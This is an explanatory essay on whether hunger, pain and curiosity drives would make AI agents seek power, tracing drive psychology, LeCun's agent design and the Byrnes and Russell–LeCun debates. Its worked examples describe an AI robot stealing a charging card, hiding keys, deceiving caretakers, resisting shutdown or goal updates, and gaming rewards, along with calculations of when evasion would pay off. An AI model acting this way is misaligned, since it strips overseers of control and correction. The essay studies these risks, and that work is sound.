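# Would Hunger, Pain and Curiosity Make Artificial Agents Seek Power?

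## What a drive is, and what counts as seeking power

In AI safety research, power-seeking means behaviour by which an artificial agent gains or keeps the ability to bring about many different outcomes, including power over people. A drive is an internal signal that makes some states good or bad in themselves for an agent, and so moves it to act. Hunger, pain and curiosity are examples in animals, and some designs for advanced AI give machines a counterpart of each. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed such a design. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2023 that each of the three drives would give a capable agent a reason to gain control over its surroundings and over people. LeCun and others answer that power-seeking needs a separate drive to dominate, and that machines lack this drive unless someone builds it in.

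The dispute takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, and from the psychology of motivation.

### Reward, value and what an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and then receives a new state and a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. For example, the reward function for a robot that delivers parcels in an office building might add a point for each parcel and a small novelty bonus whenever the robot enters a place it has not seen before. It might also subtract points when the robot's battery is low or a sensor registers damage to its body.

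The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that the robot collects more reward over time, with later reward counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ is the reward at the step after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A ten-step delay reduces a reward to about 35 per cent of its value when γ = 0.9, and to about 90 per cent when γ = 0.99. A robot with a low discount factor has little reason to do anything whose reward comes late, which usually includes gaining control over its surroundings.

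Most such agents also learn a value function, or critic: an estimate of how much discounted reward will follow from a given state. The corridor that leads to the charger earns the robot nothing, yet it should have a high value when the battery is low. A common learning rule gets it there by small corrections:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the current estimate for the state the robot has just left, s′ is the state it has entered, r is the reward it received on the way, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose docking earns 10 points and ends the trip, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and every estimate starts at zero. The first time the robot docks, the value of the doorway beside the charger rises to 5. On the next trip, the value of the corridor in front of the doorway rises to 2.25, although the robot has never received a reward in the corridor. After many trips, the doorway's value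 settles near 10 and the corridor's near 9.

Training preserves whatever policy and estimates earned reward in the situations that came up, but it does not copy the reward function into the robot. If every charger in the training building stood under a green lamp, a robot that heads for chargers and a robot that heads for green lamps would score the same. They would behave differently only in a building with different lamps. Engineers can also switch off the reward function once training ends, and the robot will keep acting on what it has learned. So a claim about what a trained agent wants is a claim about the states it steers towards, in new situations as well as old ones, and implies nothing about feeling. The reward code is evidence for such a claim but does not prove it.

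### Built-in and acquired drives

Psychologists met a similar problem with animals. According to *Drives*, an encyclopaedia entry by Young and Brown, Robert Woodworth brought the word "drive" into American psychology in 1918. He took it from mechanics, where a machine's drive is the energy that makes it go. Clark Hull, the leading learning theorist at Yale in the 1930s, then tied the idea to bodily needs. He proposed that an animal repeats what it did just before a need diminished. But some needs don't prompt action. A person in a room full of carbon monoxide needs to leave but feels no urge to. Neal Miller and Hobart Mowrer, two younger psychologists at Yale, therefore restated Hull's hypothesis to cover only the needs an organism can detect, which they called drives, according to *Neal E. Miller*, a memoir by one of Miller's students (Coons, 2014). A robot with an empty battery has a need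 even if it has no gauge, but it has a drive only when a gauge reading affects how good or bad its situation counts as being.

Primary drives are the ones an animal has without learning them, such as hunger and the urge to escape pain. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, a 1949 list of proposed laws, Hull described how hunger changes when an animal goes without food. It rises for about three hours, levels off, climbs again to a peak at about 59 hours and then falls because starvation weakens the animal. Miller tested whether a fall in hunger is rewarding apart from the pleasure of eating. He and M. L. Kessen delivered food through a tube into the stomachs of hungry rats, and the rats still learned which turn in a maze led to the delivery. Taste and swallowing may also be rewarding, as Coons notes, but the rats learned without them.

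Curiosity fits this scheme less well because it isn't a response to a shortage in the body. Several psychologists of the 1950s, including Robert White and Harry Harlow, concluded that animals explore and handle things without being driven by hunger or thirst. For example, a young bird practises flying before it uses flight to find food.

Engineers have since turned the idea of a bodily drive into a reward function. In most reinforcement learning the designer simply decides what earns reward. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, instead derive the reward from the state of the body. Each internal variable h has a set point h\*, the level at which it is satisfied. For a single variable the drive can be simply the distance between the two, and the reward is the amount by which an action shrinks it:

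d(h) = |h\* − h|  and  reward = d(before) − d(after)

Suppose the robot's battery has a set point of 80 per cent. At 30 per cent the drive is 50, and a charge of 20 points lowers it to 30, for a reward of 20. The same charge at 80 per cent overshoots the set point and gives a reward of −20. The value of electricity to this robot therefore depends on how full its battery is. Under this formula the drive keeps growing as the battery empties, whereas on Hull's curve starvation eventually weakens the drive.

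Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, a review of artificial agents that monitor their own condition, puts energy, heat and strain on the motors into one bodily cost and subtracts it from the reward for the task. With the novelty bonus added, the delivery robot's reward function reads:

reward = parcels delivered − λ × (battery cost + damage cost) + β × novelty

The weights λ and β set how much the body and the bonus count against the parcels. Candia-Rivera suggests that such a subtraction may prevent success at the task from compensating for serious harm to the body. Subtraction alone cannot guarantee this, because for any fixed weight and any limited harm, enough parcels will outweigh the damage. The review also distinguishes bodily regulation from curiosity. A novelty bonus requires something new in the environment, while a low battery still matters in a room the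 robot already knows well.

Acquired drives are those an animal learns, and the best evidence for them comes from Miller's experiment on fear. He put rats in the white half of a two-part box and shocked them until they learned to run through a door into the black half. Then he shut the door and stopped the shocks. Even without shocks, the rats defecated and showed other signs of fear when they were back in the white half. A small wheel beside the door opened it. Rats that turned the wheel by accident escaped, and in later trials they quickly learned to turn it.

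The rats had learned to run during the shocks, so running alone could have been a leftover habit. But turning the wheel was new, and they learned it when there were no shocks to escape. It only got them away from the white walls and so relieved their fear. Like hunger, the learned fear made the animals look for a means of relief, and the relief rewarded them for finding one.

Two later findings limit what one can conclude from this. *Fear conditioning and extinction as a function of escape* reports that, once the shocks had ended, rats that had escaped from white to black took nearly twice as many trials to stop fleeing as rats that had escaped from black to white. This suggests that rats may already be somewhat uneasy about white places before the experiment. *Learning and Motivation*, a summary of Miller's work, reports that he tried and failed to show that hunger can also become a learned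 drive. So although there is good evidence that fear attaches to new objects, one cannot assume that every drive does.

Miller's rats learned what to fear, but their fear grew out of pain, which they could feel from birth. Hull describes all secondary drives as forming this way. A neutral stimulus becomes able to set off a drive because it has repeatedly accompanied the rise and sudden fall of an existing drive. A machine might learn a drive in a stronger sense, without any built-in signal to base it on.

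### Three ways a robot could come to be hungry

A programmer can write hunger directly into the delivery robot's code. Suppose the robot plans by predicting where each course of action leads and scoring the predictions with the same code that computes the battery cost. The drive is then a few lines of software that an engineer can read, and the set point is a number the engineer can change. LeCun's design contains a fixed module of this sort, called the intrinsic cost.

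The value function can also learn to anticipate the output of the written code. A robot that has twice fallen down a dark stairwell will come to rate the top of the stairs as bad, even though no programmer mentioned stairs. Miller's rats came to fear the white compartment in the same way. The aversion attaches to whatever preceded the harm, which may include people. If the damage sensor fires each time a technician opens the casing, the robot will learn to give a low value to a technician's approach. The aversion can also outlast its cause if learning stops when the robot leaves the factory, because the estimate then stays where it was. If the robot keeps learning and no harm follows, the estimate drifts back towards zero, much as the rats eventually stopped fleeing.

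The remaining possibility is that training produces the hunger even though nobody coded it. If the reward function counts only parcels, training will still favour robots that stay charged, because a robot with a flat battery delivers nothing. One such robot might work out each morning that it needs power for the day's parcels. Another might simply find a low battery bad, and would go to the charger even on the night before the building closes for good, when there are no parcels left to deliver. The two could be indistinguishable during training. The term "learned drive" covers both this uncoded hunger and the fear of the stairwell, but only the uncoded hunger would thwart an engineer who tried to prevent a drive by leaving it out of the code.

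A sceptic could doubt that the robot's last trip to the charger shows a drive. In their entry's section on acquired drives, Young and Brown describe the view that people learn to react without learning to be motivated. On this view, an office secretary types because typing has brought rewards, not because of a drive to type. The robot may likewise have a habit of docking at night. We can test this as Miller did with his wheel, by blocking the usual route and seeing whether the robot finds a new one. Even finding a new route wouldn't show what the robot is after, since a robot that wants a charged battery only for the sake of parcels would also look for another route. The test therefore has to be run on a night with no parcels to come.

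### Power as a means and power as an end

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps the agent get something else. For the robot that cares only about parcels, a full battery is an instrumental goal. Power is the ability to bring about many different outcomes, so it is useful for many purposes. Money, keys, allies and knowledge of the building all give an agent some power. Mathematicians have defined power precisely in several ways. One measure, empowerment, is how much an agent's actions can determine what it later observes, expressed in bits.

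Taken literally, this definition counts nearly every sensible act as seeking power. A robot can do more with a charged battery than a flat one, so walking to the charger increases its power. Nobody in the dispute worries about that, because it is ordinary competence. The concern is with agents that secure far more than they currently need, or that gain options by reducing what others can do. Examples are a robot that parks across the charger so that no other robot can use it, and one that hides the key to the mains switch from the caretaker. A robot that memorises the position of every charger in the building is a borderline case. Researchers who count any gain in options as power-seeking will find a lot of it in their simulations.

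The robot with the key may want it only to protect its electricity supply, in which case power is a means and the robot needs no interest in ruling anybody. Or it may want power for its own sake. We can't tell which by watching it hide the key. Young and Brown describe a man who works hard, wins his employer's praise, gets a raise, buys a car, gets a date because of the car and thereby thwarts a rival. Any of these might be his goal, and the sequence doesn't show which. With the robot, it would help to fit a cell that never runs down and see whether the robot hands back the key.

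Psychology has no settled account of why people seek power. Writers on motivation have often attributed the pursuit of money, status and power to learned drives, but Young and Brown complain that few of them say exactly what a person learns. One alternative they report is that people who seem driven towards money are anxious without it, and this fear motivates them. White thought instead that people have a separate motive to become competent in dealing with their environment. That comes close to wanting power for its own sake, though it involves no wish to dominate others.

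An agent can also come to value a means as an end. Hull held that whatever regularly accompanies a reward becomes rewarding itself, and a value function behaves in a similar way. If holding the key has always come before a full battery, holding the key will acquire a high value. A robot that has stopped learning may keep guarding the key even after a power cell that never runs out has made it useless. In this way, an agent that began with only hunger, and no drive to dominate, could end up pursuing control for its own sake.

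The question therefore has two parts. The first is whether a capable agent with a drive like hunger, pain or curiosity, but no built-in drive for control, would gain control over its environment and over people as a side effect. The second is whether actual training produces agents with such drives. If only the first answer is yes, the danger is limited to a kind of machine that engineers could choose not to build. If only the second is yes, robots will have drives, such as a hunger that sends them to the charger, but those drives won't lead to control over their environment and people.

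## The argument that hunger, pain and curiosity each give a reason to seek control

The idea that a hungry machine would try to gain control began as an objection to one design. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) sketches an agent that would learn and plan more like animals do, and would act on built-in motives instead of external rewards. The paper is a research vision, so it describes these motives in a few sentences and gives no code for them.

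### How LeCun's agent decides what to do

The agent has an actor, which proposes a series of actions, and a world model, which predicts their results. A cost module scores each predicted state with a single number for the agent's discomfort, which LeCun calls energy. The agent tries to minimise this number, which is equivalent to maximising reward, as an ordinary reinforcement learner does, with the sign reversed.

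The cost has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC, the fixed intrinsic cost, scores the state s with a weighted sum of terms, one for each drive. An engineer defines the hunger term, but another module, the configurator, sets the weights to suit the task, so how much hunger counts can vary between tasks. TC, the trainable critic, forecasts future intrinsic cost. To train it, the agent stores past states with the intrinsic cost that followed them, then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between the forecast and that later cost.

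Suppose the delivery robot runs on this design and has to decide how to spend the evening. The actor proposes a route, the world model predicts the states along it, and the cost module adds up their discomfort. The actor then keeps changing the route to lower the total until it finds no better one. The robot takes the first step of that route and plans again from wherever it ends up. LeCun also gives the agent a faster mode, in which it reacts to what it perceives without using the world model. Training can copy the results of slow planning into the fast mode.

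For a robot of this kind, hunger means low energy reserves, and pain covers excessive force on the body and dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity. Curiosity lowers the intrinsic cost of new situations, so the agent gathers varied experience for training its world model. LeCun mentions other possible drives, including liking people's company and praise and finding their pain unpleasant. He also suggests that influencing the state of the world could feel good to the agent. That is closer to a desire for control than hunger is, although Byrnes doesn't base his argument on it. LeCun wants neither learning nor outside modification to change the intrinsic cost, to keep the agent from drifting into bad behaviour.

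### From discomfort to control

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argued that each drive gives an agent a reason to seek control. A hungry agent may work out that people might not want to recharge it. It then has a reason to solve that problem, perhaps by sweet-talking them, or better still by reaching a position where it can recharge itself without permission. People matter to a pain-avoiding agent because they might hurt it or be unable or unwilling to protect it. A curious agent may expect people to run out of interesting things for it to do, and with more control it could look for novelty on its own.

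The argument is the same for hunger, pain and curiosity. The agent cares about some future condition that people can affect. They may not act as it wants, and control would end its dependence on them. The argument does not require the separate drive to dominate that LeCun considers necessary.

A made-up example shows how this reasoning could work in LeCun's planner. A caretaker plugs the delivery robot in every night, but the robot's world model gives a 5 per cent chance each night that he will forget or refuse. A night with a flat battery causes 100 units of discomfort, so relying on the caretaker causes an average of 5 units a night. The robot could instead take a spare card for the charging room and never need the caretaker again. The planner counts the effort of taking the card as 20 units. Over 30 nights, relying on the caretaker would cause an average of 150 units, so the planner picks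 the card, even though nobody wrote any code about cards or caretakers.

The drives differ in what people must do, or fail to do, before the robot has a reason to seek control. Hunger gives it one only if somebody withholds or forgets a charge. Pain can give it one even when people mean well, because a technician's repairs may set off the damage sensor, or a caretaker may be unable to stop a flood in the basement. Curiosity gives it one even if nobody does anything wrong, because the robot will eventually run out of new rooms in the building to explore.

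Byrnes has noted that in most agents of this general type, a part of the reward function that has never fired has no influence on what the agent currently wants. A robot that had never been damaged would then have no motive to guard against damage. In LeCun's design, however, the intrinsic cost also scores the states that the world model predicts, so a robot could act to prevent pain it had never felt, provided that it could predict the injury.

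Byrnes concludes that the agent would want power and control over its situation. This could mean going to the charger unasked, which is ordinary competence, taking a card that the caretaker might object to losing, or flattering or deceiving him. The three-part argument establishes the direction in which each drive pushes, but how far an agent would go depends on quantities that Byrnes doesn't try to estimate.

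### Where the reasoning comes from

Byrnes was applying an older idea called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals tend to adopt the same instrumental goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of it in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change, unless their designers deliberately counteracted these tendencies. Omohundro's "drives" are instrumental goals that follow from whatever other goals a system has, whereas LeCun's hunger is programmed in from the start.

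Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, made the point with a robot that wants to fetch coffee. Byrnes quotes his line, "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". The robot doesn't need to fear death to resist being switched off, because it can't deliver coffee when it is off. Byrnes's hungry agent wants a full battery instead of coffee. The case for hunger is somewhat stronger because the coffee errand ends when the cup arrives, while the battery will run low again, which gives the hungry robot a lasting interest in who controls the charger.

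### What has to be true of the agent

The 2023 post leaves several premises unstated. One is that the agent must look far enough ahead for the benefits of control to outweigh what it gives up to get it. Over three nights, the delivery robot loses only 15 units by relying on the caretaker, so the card isn't worth taking. Byrnes states this condition explicitly in *The technical alignment problem*, part of an online series that he last revised in January 2026. He writes that instrumental convergence comes from preferences about the future, especially the distant future (weeks, months or longer away), because investments in future options then have time to produce benefits.

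LeCun's agent meets this condition in principle, since its ultimate goal is to minimise discomfort over the long run, but in practice it might plan only a few steps ahead. The critic could make up for this by coming to rate the card highly for its own sake, as with the key to the mains switch. Even a planner that looked one evening ahead would then favour picking up a card.

The agent also needs a model of people. A robot with no idea of what the caretaker believes or wants would notice that charging sometimes fails, and it might still take the card, but it couldn't flatter him or hide the card from him. LeCun says that the world model must cope with a world that is hard to predict, particularly when other intelligent agents are in it. He treats this as a problem of prediction, but an agent that solved it would also be better able to manipulate people.

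The argument also requires a feasible way to gain control. Suppose the caretaker notices a missing card one time in ten, and responds by leaving the robot flat for 20 nights. Being caught would mean a loss of 2,000 units, so the risk adds 200 units to the expected loss from taking the card. The robot then does better to keep asking, which loses it 150 units, than to take the card, which loses it 220 on average. A robot in a well-guarded building may therefore behave well even though it has the same hunger as one that steals.

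Finally, the argument requires that no stronger motive stands in the way. LeCun's social drives are meant to supply such a motive, but Byrnes argues at length in his post that nobody yet knows how to write them. Even a motive that works may have limits. Suppose the robot faced no risk of discovery but received a penalty of 200 units for taking things without permission. The total for taking the card would again be 220 units. If the robot planned one month ahead, it would keep asking the caretaker. If it planned two months ahead, the total for asking would be 300 units, and it would take the card. A fixed penalty for each theft won't deter the robot when the benefit grows every night, unless the penalty is very large or the planning window is short.

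These conditions are ordinary, because people who want useful autonomous agents want them to plan ahead, understand others and have access to things. But a simple machine can have a hunger signal and meet none of these conditions, so one can't infer from the signal alone that it will seek power.

### Removing the drives, or treating the agents well

One reply Byrnes anticipated is that engineers could leave hunger, pain and curiosity out of the intrinsic cost. He answered that curiosity may be essential for the agent to work at all, though he now suggests in his series that engineers could probably turn it off once the agent is intelligent enough. He also answered that many other motives give an agent a reason to seek control, including ones we would want an AI to have, such as wanting to design a better solar cell. A flat battery or a programmer who gave it a different job could also frustrate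 an agent with that aim.

This second answer works against the reply, but it changes what the argument is about. If nearly any long-term aim gives an agent a reason to seek control, then hunger, pain and curiosity are only examples, and a robot without them isn't much safer than one with them. The delivery robot that cares only about parcels would want the card too. The three drives add a reason that persists between jobs, since a hungry robot wants a charge even when there are no parcels left to deliver.

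The other reply is that people feel hunger, pain and curiosity and still make good colleagues, so we only need to treat the machines well. Byrnes answered that people also have other motives, including kindness, friendship and respect for norms. He pointed to sociopaths, who get hungry and feel pain too. Being treated kindly doesn't make them kind. They may cooperate to gain someone's trust, then betray that person when circumstances change. In his view, an AI would value kindness for its own sake only if someone built that motive into it.

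Byrnes's comparison with sociopaths is a reasonable answer to the hope that good treatment would make an agent loyal, but it doesn't address the possibility that good treatment could work without loyalty. If the caretaker fails only one night in a thousand, the delivery robot loses an average of 0.1 units a night by relying on him, or 3 over a month. It would still lose 20 by taking the card. The robot therefore has no reason to take the card for any plan shorter than 200 nights, even though it hasn't become fond of anybody.

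He came closer to it in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, published in July 2026. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, and "AGI", artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do.) Asked whether laws and markets would keep self-interested machines cooperative, he agreed that the machines would benefit from cooperating at first. He expects this to change as they grow in number and competence, until they could run the world without people. The robot would likewise lose less by taking the card as it became more able. If it lost 1 unit instead of 20, it would make up the loss after ten nights, even with the dependable caretaker. The reply therefore holds only while good treatment reduces the benefit of control by more than growing ability reduces the loss from taking it.

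The FAQ's answer to why people shouldn't just be nice to the machines is the example of the Native American groups who were generous to arriving European colonists and suffered for it. The comparison shows that generosity doesn't guarantee a generous response. It is weaker evidence about hunger or pain in particular, since the colonists wanted land and wealth as well as safety and food.

### Why builders want signals like these

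LeCun's design gives the agent motives because programming every behaviour directly takes more work, and behaviour programmed that way breaks down when conditions change. An agent with an objective can find another way to meet it. A robot with a hunger term can get around a blocked corridor that no programmer anticipated, and the same ability could lead it to the spare card.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, make a related argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI systems that learn from human text and ratings will struggle to go far beyond what people already know. An expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it can't give it credit for making a better cake than they expect. Silver and Sutton propose "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action, such as someone eating the cake and reporting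 whether it tasted good. Their list of possible reward signals includes hunger and pleasure/pain, as well as profit, exam results and energy consumption.

The signals listed in the chapter only partly resemble LeCun's intrinsic cost. Most are measurements of the world, and the pain in one example is a user's headache. An assistant can learn to relieve headaches without having anything like pain itself, so the chapter doesn't propose building hungry machines. It still bears on Byrnes's argument, which requires agents with foresight, because Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue measured quantities over months or years and accept short-term losses on the way.

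The chapter also reports a hypothesis that pursuing a single such signal very effectively could be enough to produce broad intelligence, because even a simple goal in a complex world requires many skills. If so, those skills would presumably include persuading people and acquiring resources.

Silver and Sutton propose that users steer such agents by stating an aim, which a neural network would turn into a reward by combining measurements. For example, "Improve my fitness" might become a function of heart rate, sleep and steps. The system would adjust the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction, which would let it correct a reward that had gone wrong.

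### Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton

In his April 2025 response, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agreed that powerful future AI would probably learn in roughly this way, but disputed that the steering would work. An agent that maximised the fitness score could force its user to exercise endlessly and stop the user from switching it off. It could also strap the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent with five years to raise someone's Spanish exam result could make copies of itself to earn or steal money, which might be useful for hiring tutors or bribing the examiner. These are cases of specification gaming, in which an agent scores well on its reward function as written, but in a way its designer didn't want.

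These examples no longer involve hunger or pain. The threat to the agent is now the user's power to switch it off or change its goal, where earlier it was the caretaker's forgetfulness about the battery. Byrnes doubted that user feedback would help, because users could only choose among different combinations of measurements, and he considered every combination dangerous for a sufficiently capable agent to maximise. He said the chapter describes this mechanism vaguely and admitted that he might have misread it. He also accepted that rewarding only short-term results might reduce the danger, but the agents would then lose the long-term planning that makes them attractive.

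Agents may also fail to pursue their reward at all, because a planner uses its learned value function to judge new plans. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though it would rate highly under the brain's built-in reward. The person may even take medication that blocks the drug's effect. He calls this goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing, in a new situation, a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. An AI could likewise come to pursue something other than a full battery, or could tamper with its own reward function.

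This makes the three-part argument less certain as a prediction about any one drive, but Byrnes doesn't find that reassuring. In the FAQ he argues that such agents are ruthless because they lack an intrinsic concern for whether people live or die, and that inaccurate or mixed goals don't supply it. This claim is broader than the one he made in 2023, and it depends more on the agents' lack of kindness than on their hunger.

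Byrnes's evidence for this is largely a pattern in existing systems. In one case he cites, a student used an evolutionary algorithm to create a program to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. The program learned to request moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default. Examples like this show that search finds routes to a score that nobody intended, but they don't show an agent reasoning about people in order to escape their control. Byrnes extrapolates to more capable planners for that step.

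### Why he exempts language models

Byrnes excludes language models, today's best-known AI systems, from much of the argument. These models first learn by predicting text. When the next letter in a training document is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. The model learns to output what it observes, without any reward or wish to imitate anyone.

The kind of agent that LeCun or Silver and Sutton describe has no such shortcut. Byrnes illustrates this with a man, Ahmed, who queues for ice cream. An observer without social instincts learns from Ahmed that queuing is possible and leads to ice cream, but joins the queue only if it already wants ice cream. In the same way, a reward-driven agent could watch people being kind all day and learn only how kindness works and what it can obtain. A language model that has learned from kind people's words, however, tends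 to produce similar words. Byrnes therefore took the apparent niceness of such models in 2025 as some real evidence in their favour, with caveats about prompts that break their usual behaviour.

Language models are only partly exempt, because developers also train them with rewards, for instance for solving problems whose answers a program can check. In 2025 Byrnes judged that this training contributed a small but increasing amount to the models' abilities, and he saw a small but increasing amount of ruthless behaviour along with it. The 2026 FAQ keeps the exemption on the ground that imitation still mostly determines what language models do, but adds that rewards seem to push them towards ruthlessness. If he is right, a language model's good behaviour is weak evidence about how LeCun's agent would behave, and the exemption shrinks as developers rely more on rewards.

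The argument therefore applies mainly to systems that nobody has yet built at full strength, though several groups are trying. The FAQ names LeCun's AMI Labs, Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and Sutton's Oak Lab, and Byrnes puts the brain-inspired work of his own employer, Astera, in the same category. He calls this way of building AI terrifying but not certain to be fatal. He thinks that human brains also choose actions by reinforcement learning and planning. Since most people are not ruthless, he infers that some reward function probably exists that would make a capable agent care about others.

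## The argument that power-seeking needs a separate drive to dominate

Byrnes's argument requires only an agent that cares about something people can affect. LeCun thinks people who fear such agents have confused intelligence with a desire to dominate.

### Intelligence without ambition

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made this case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. Intelligence, they argue, is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and use them to pursue a goal, but it doesn't determine what the goal is. Humans associate intelligence with dominance because it helped our ancestors, who were often violent primates, to rise in rank and reproduce. But intelligence, like horns or claws, can help an animal survive without creating a wish to dominate.

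Natural selection gave animals their goals by building instincts for survival and reproduction into the nervous system. Machines never went through that process, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them. Zador and LeCun conclude that an accidental takeover is unlikely, and that AI weapons and lost jobs deserve more concern.

LeCun has kept to this view. He has said that political and business leaders often direct staff smarter than themselves, and that AI assistants will have built-in drives to submit, as Futurism reported. At a conference in India, he said that machines will want domination only if people hardwire that desire into them, according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026).

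Both sides accept that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's goals, and Byrnes relies on this when he argues that a clever machine could lack kindness. The comparison with employees is weaker, because they are people and usually have the social motives that Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to build.

### The evidence from animals

Zador and LeCun support their argument with examples from other species. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. The males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance, although males occasionally fight over them. Zador and LeCun infer from these and other observations that dominance-seeking is more closely correlated with testosterone than with intelligence.

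If only male elephants fight for rank, something other than intelligence must explain it, since males and females are presumably about equally intelligent. But the explanation need not be testosterone, because the sexes also differ in other ways, including what they gain by winning. Zador and LeCun cite no studies for their claims, and some animals fit them less well. An old female usually leads an African savanna elephant family. Female baboons live in strict hierarchies, and a daughter usually takes a rank close to her mother's. Animals can therefore compete over rank without male levels of testosterone.

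LeCun now gives a different explanation, telling the Indian conference that humans want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige. His own example of elephants counts against this, since the males do the fighting even though the females live in closer-knit groups.

The main argument could survive all these problems, because machines that didn't evolve might lack an appetite for rank however humans acquired theirs. Its weak step is the inference that machines without this appetite wouldn't seek power. A city that dams a river for electricity drives the animals out of the valley without any wish to dominate them.

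### Russell's coffee robot

Russell made this objection when LeCun shared the article on Facebook. Zador and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, joined the discussion. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is an edited copy of the exchange.

Russell returned to his coffee robot, whose only reward is for the coffee, and gave it a button that switches off a human who might switch it off. He said that the best plan must include pressing the button, however small the risk, although nobody gave the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct. We can check this by letting R be the reward for the coffee and p the probability that the human switches the robot off first:

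without the button: (1 − p)R

with the button: R

Pressing is better for any p above zero, as Russell said, but only if it doesn't reduce the reward. If pressing delays the coffee by one step, the reward shrinks to γR, and the robot should press only when p is greater than 1 − γ. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, it would not press if the chance of a human switching it off were below 1 per cent.

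Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they will retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If retaliation stops the errand with probability q, pressing is worth (1 − q)R, so the robot should press only when q is smaller than p. Retaliation would be no threat to an omnipotent robot, but such a robot would have countless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Zador compared killing people to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, a valid but unlikely choice.

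Russell replied that his claim was only about the best action in the example as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. Zador's objection is much stronger against the claim that a robot would kill people than against the claim that it would escape their control, because a robot behind a force field has hurt nobody but people can no longer control it.

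### LeCun's answers to Russell

LeCun didn't deny that a goal could give a robot a reason to protect itself, but he argued that this would be temporary, weak and easy to correct.

The robot would protect itself only temporarily, because it no longer needs to once it has delivered the coffee. This argument works for a single errand, but hunger recurs, so an agent that gets hungry would keep having a reason to protect itself.

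LeCun argued that an instrumental drive to dominate would be weak because instrumental goals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". If they were stronger, he reasoned, non-social animals such as orangutans would dominate too. His own article weakens the example by mentioning that male orangutans fight. Even if they didn't, an orangutan finds its own food and would gain little by controlling other orangutans, so Russell's reasoning also predicts little domination. The delivery robot differs because it depends on its caretaker every night. A planner also gives a means as much weight as the results that depend on it, which is why the spare card was worth taking when the planning window was long.

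LeCun argued mainly that people could correct machines that went wrong. Builders would include safeguards in the objective, just as car makers fit brakes, and would add new terms when problems appeared, much as societies pass laws. If that failed, people could physically attack the machine or build a second one to neutralise it. He expected the second machine to win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

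Russell pointed out that Facebook, LeCun's own employer, had stopped maximising clicks, which suggested to him that it had given a powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun thought the episode showed that people can correct such mistakes. Bengio worried that as agents become more powerful, mistakes do more damage and leave less time to react. He also doubted that anyone could guarantee that greedy or careless people would never release a dangerous system.

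By the end of the dispute, LeCun accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of an objective, and that people must therefore be able to update it. He suggested that the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could change. But by Russell's argument, a robot that expects an update to leave it hungry has a reason to prevent the update, so LeCun can't assume that people will keep the ability to make corrections.

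LeCun's 2022 design weakens two of his earlier reassurances. In 2019 he expected machines to be easier to control than people because engineers could directly modify their built-in objectives. In 2022 he wanted the agent's built-in objective, the intrinsic cost, to be safe from outside modification. During the 2019 exchange he also posted a magazine passage reporting that he had told the BBC that robots would not have human drives such as hunger, power and self-preservation. His 2022 agent has hunger and pain, so that reassurance no longer applies to it.

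### Whether people are born wanting to live

Zador and LeCun treat survival as an instinct that evolution gave to animals. In humans, it may be only partly an instinct. Evolution could have made being alive feel good in itself, or it could have given people other wants and enough intelligence to see that death would put an end to all of them. A newborn can feel hunger and pain but has no concept of death. If the second explanation is right, these drives protect the child at first, and the fear of death comes later, when the child understands what it would lose by dying.

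People avoid injury for both kinds of reason. A pianist pulls her hand away from a hot pan because it hurts. She may also refuse to go skiing the week before a concert because an injury could stop her from playing, and that decision doesn't require a specific instinct. If people's fear of death is mostly like her caution about skiing, it is an example of what Russell described, and a machine could acquire the same fear without having evolved.

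People may have a separate drive for status, or they may learn in childhood that influence over others helps them get almost anything else. Revenge is evidence that at least some social drives are built in, because people pursue it even when it ruins their other plans. Status-seeking can be just as self-defeating, which suggests that LeCun is at least partly right about humans. But a manager may seek promotion only for the salary. LeCun's argument works only if nearly all human power-seeking comes from the separate drive, and everyday examples like these don't support so strong a claim.

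### Goals that switch off with the machine

In the Human Progress version of his March 2026 essay *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that Russell's argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". Animals' goals persist from one situation to the next because evolution favors survival. A chess program's goal applies to one game, or even one move, and no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate. Boudry thinks designers should give future AI systems similarly limited goals, which apply only while the system is running and always give way to new instructions.

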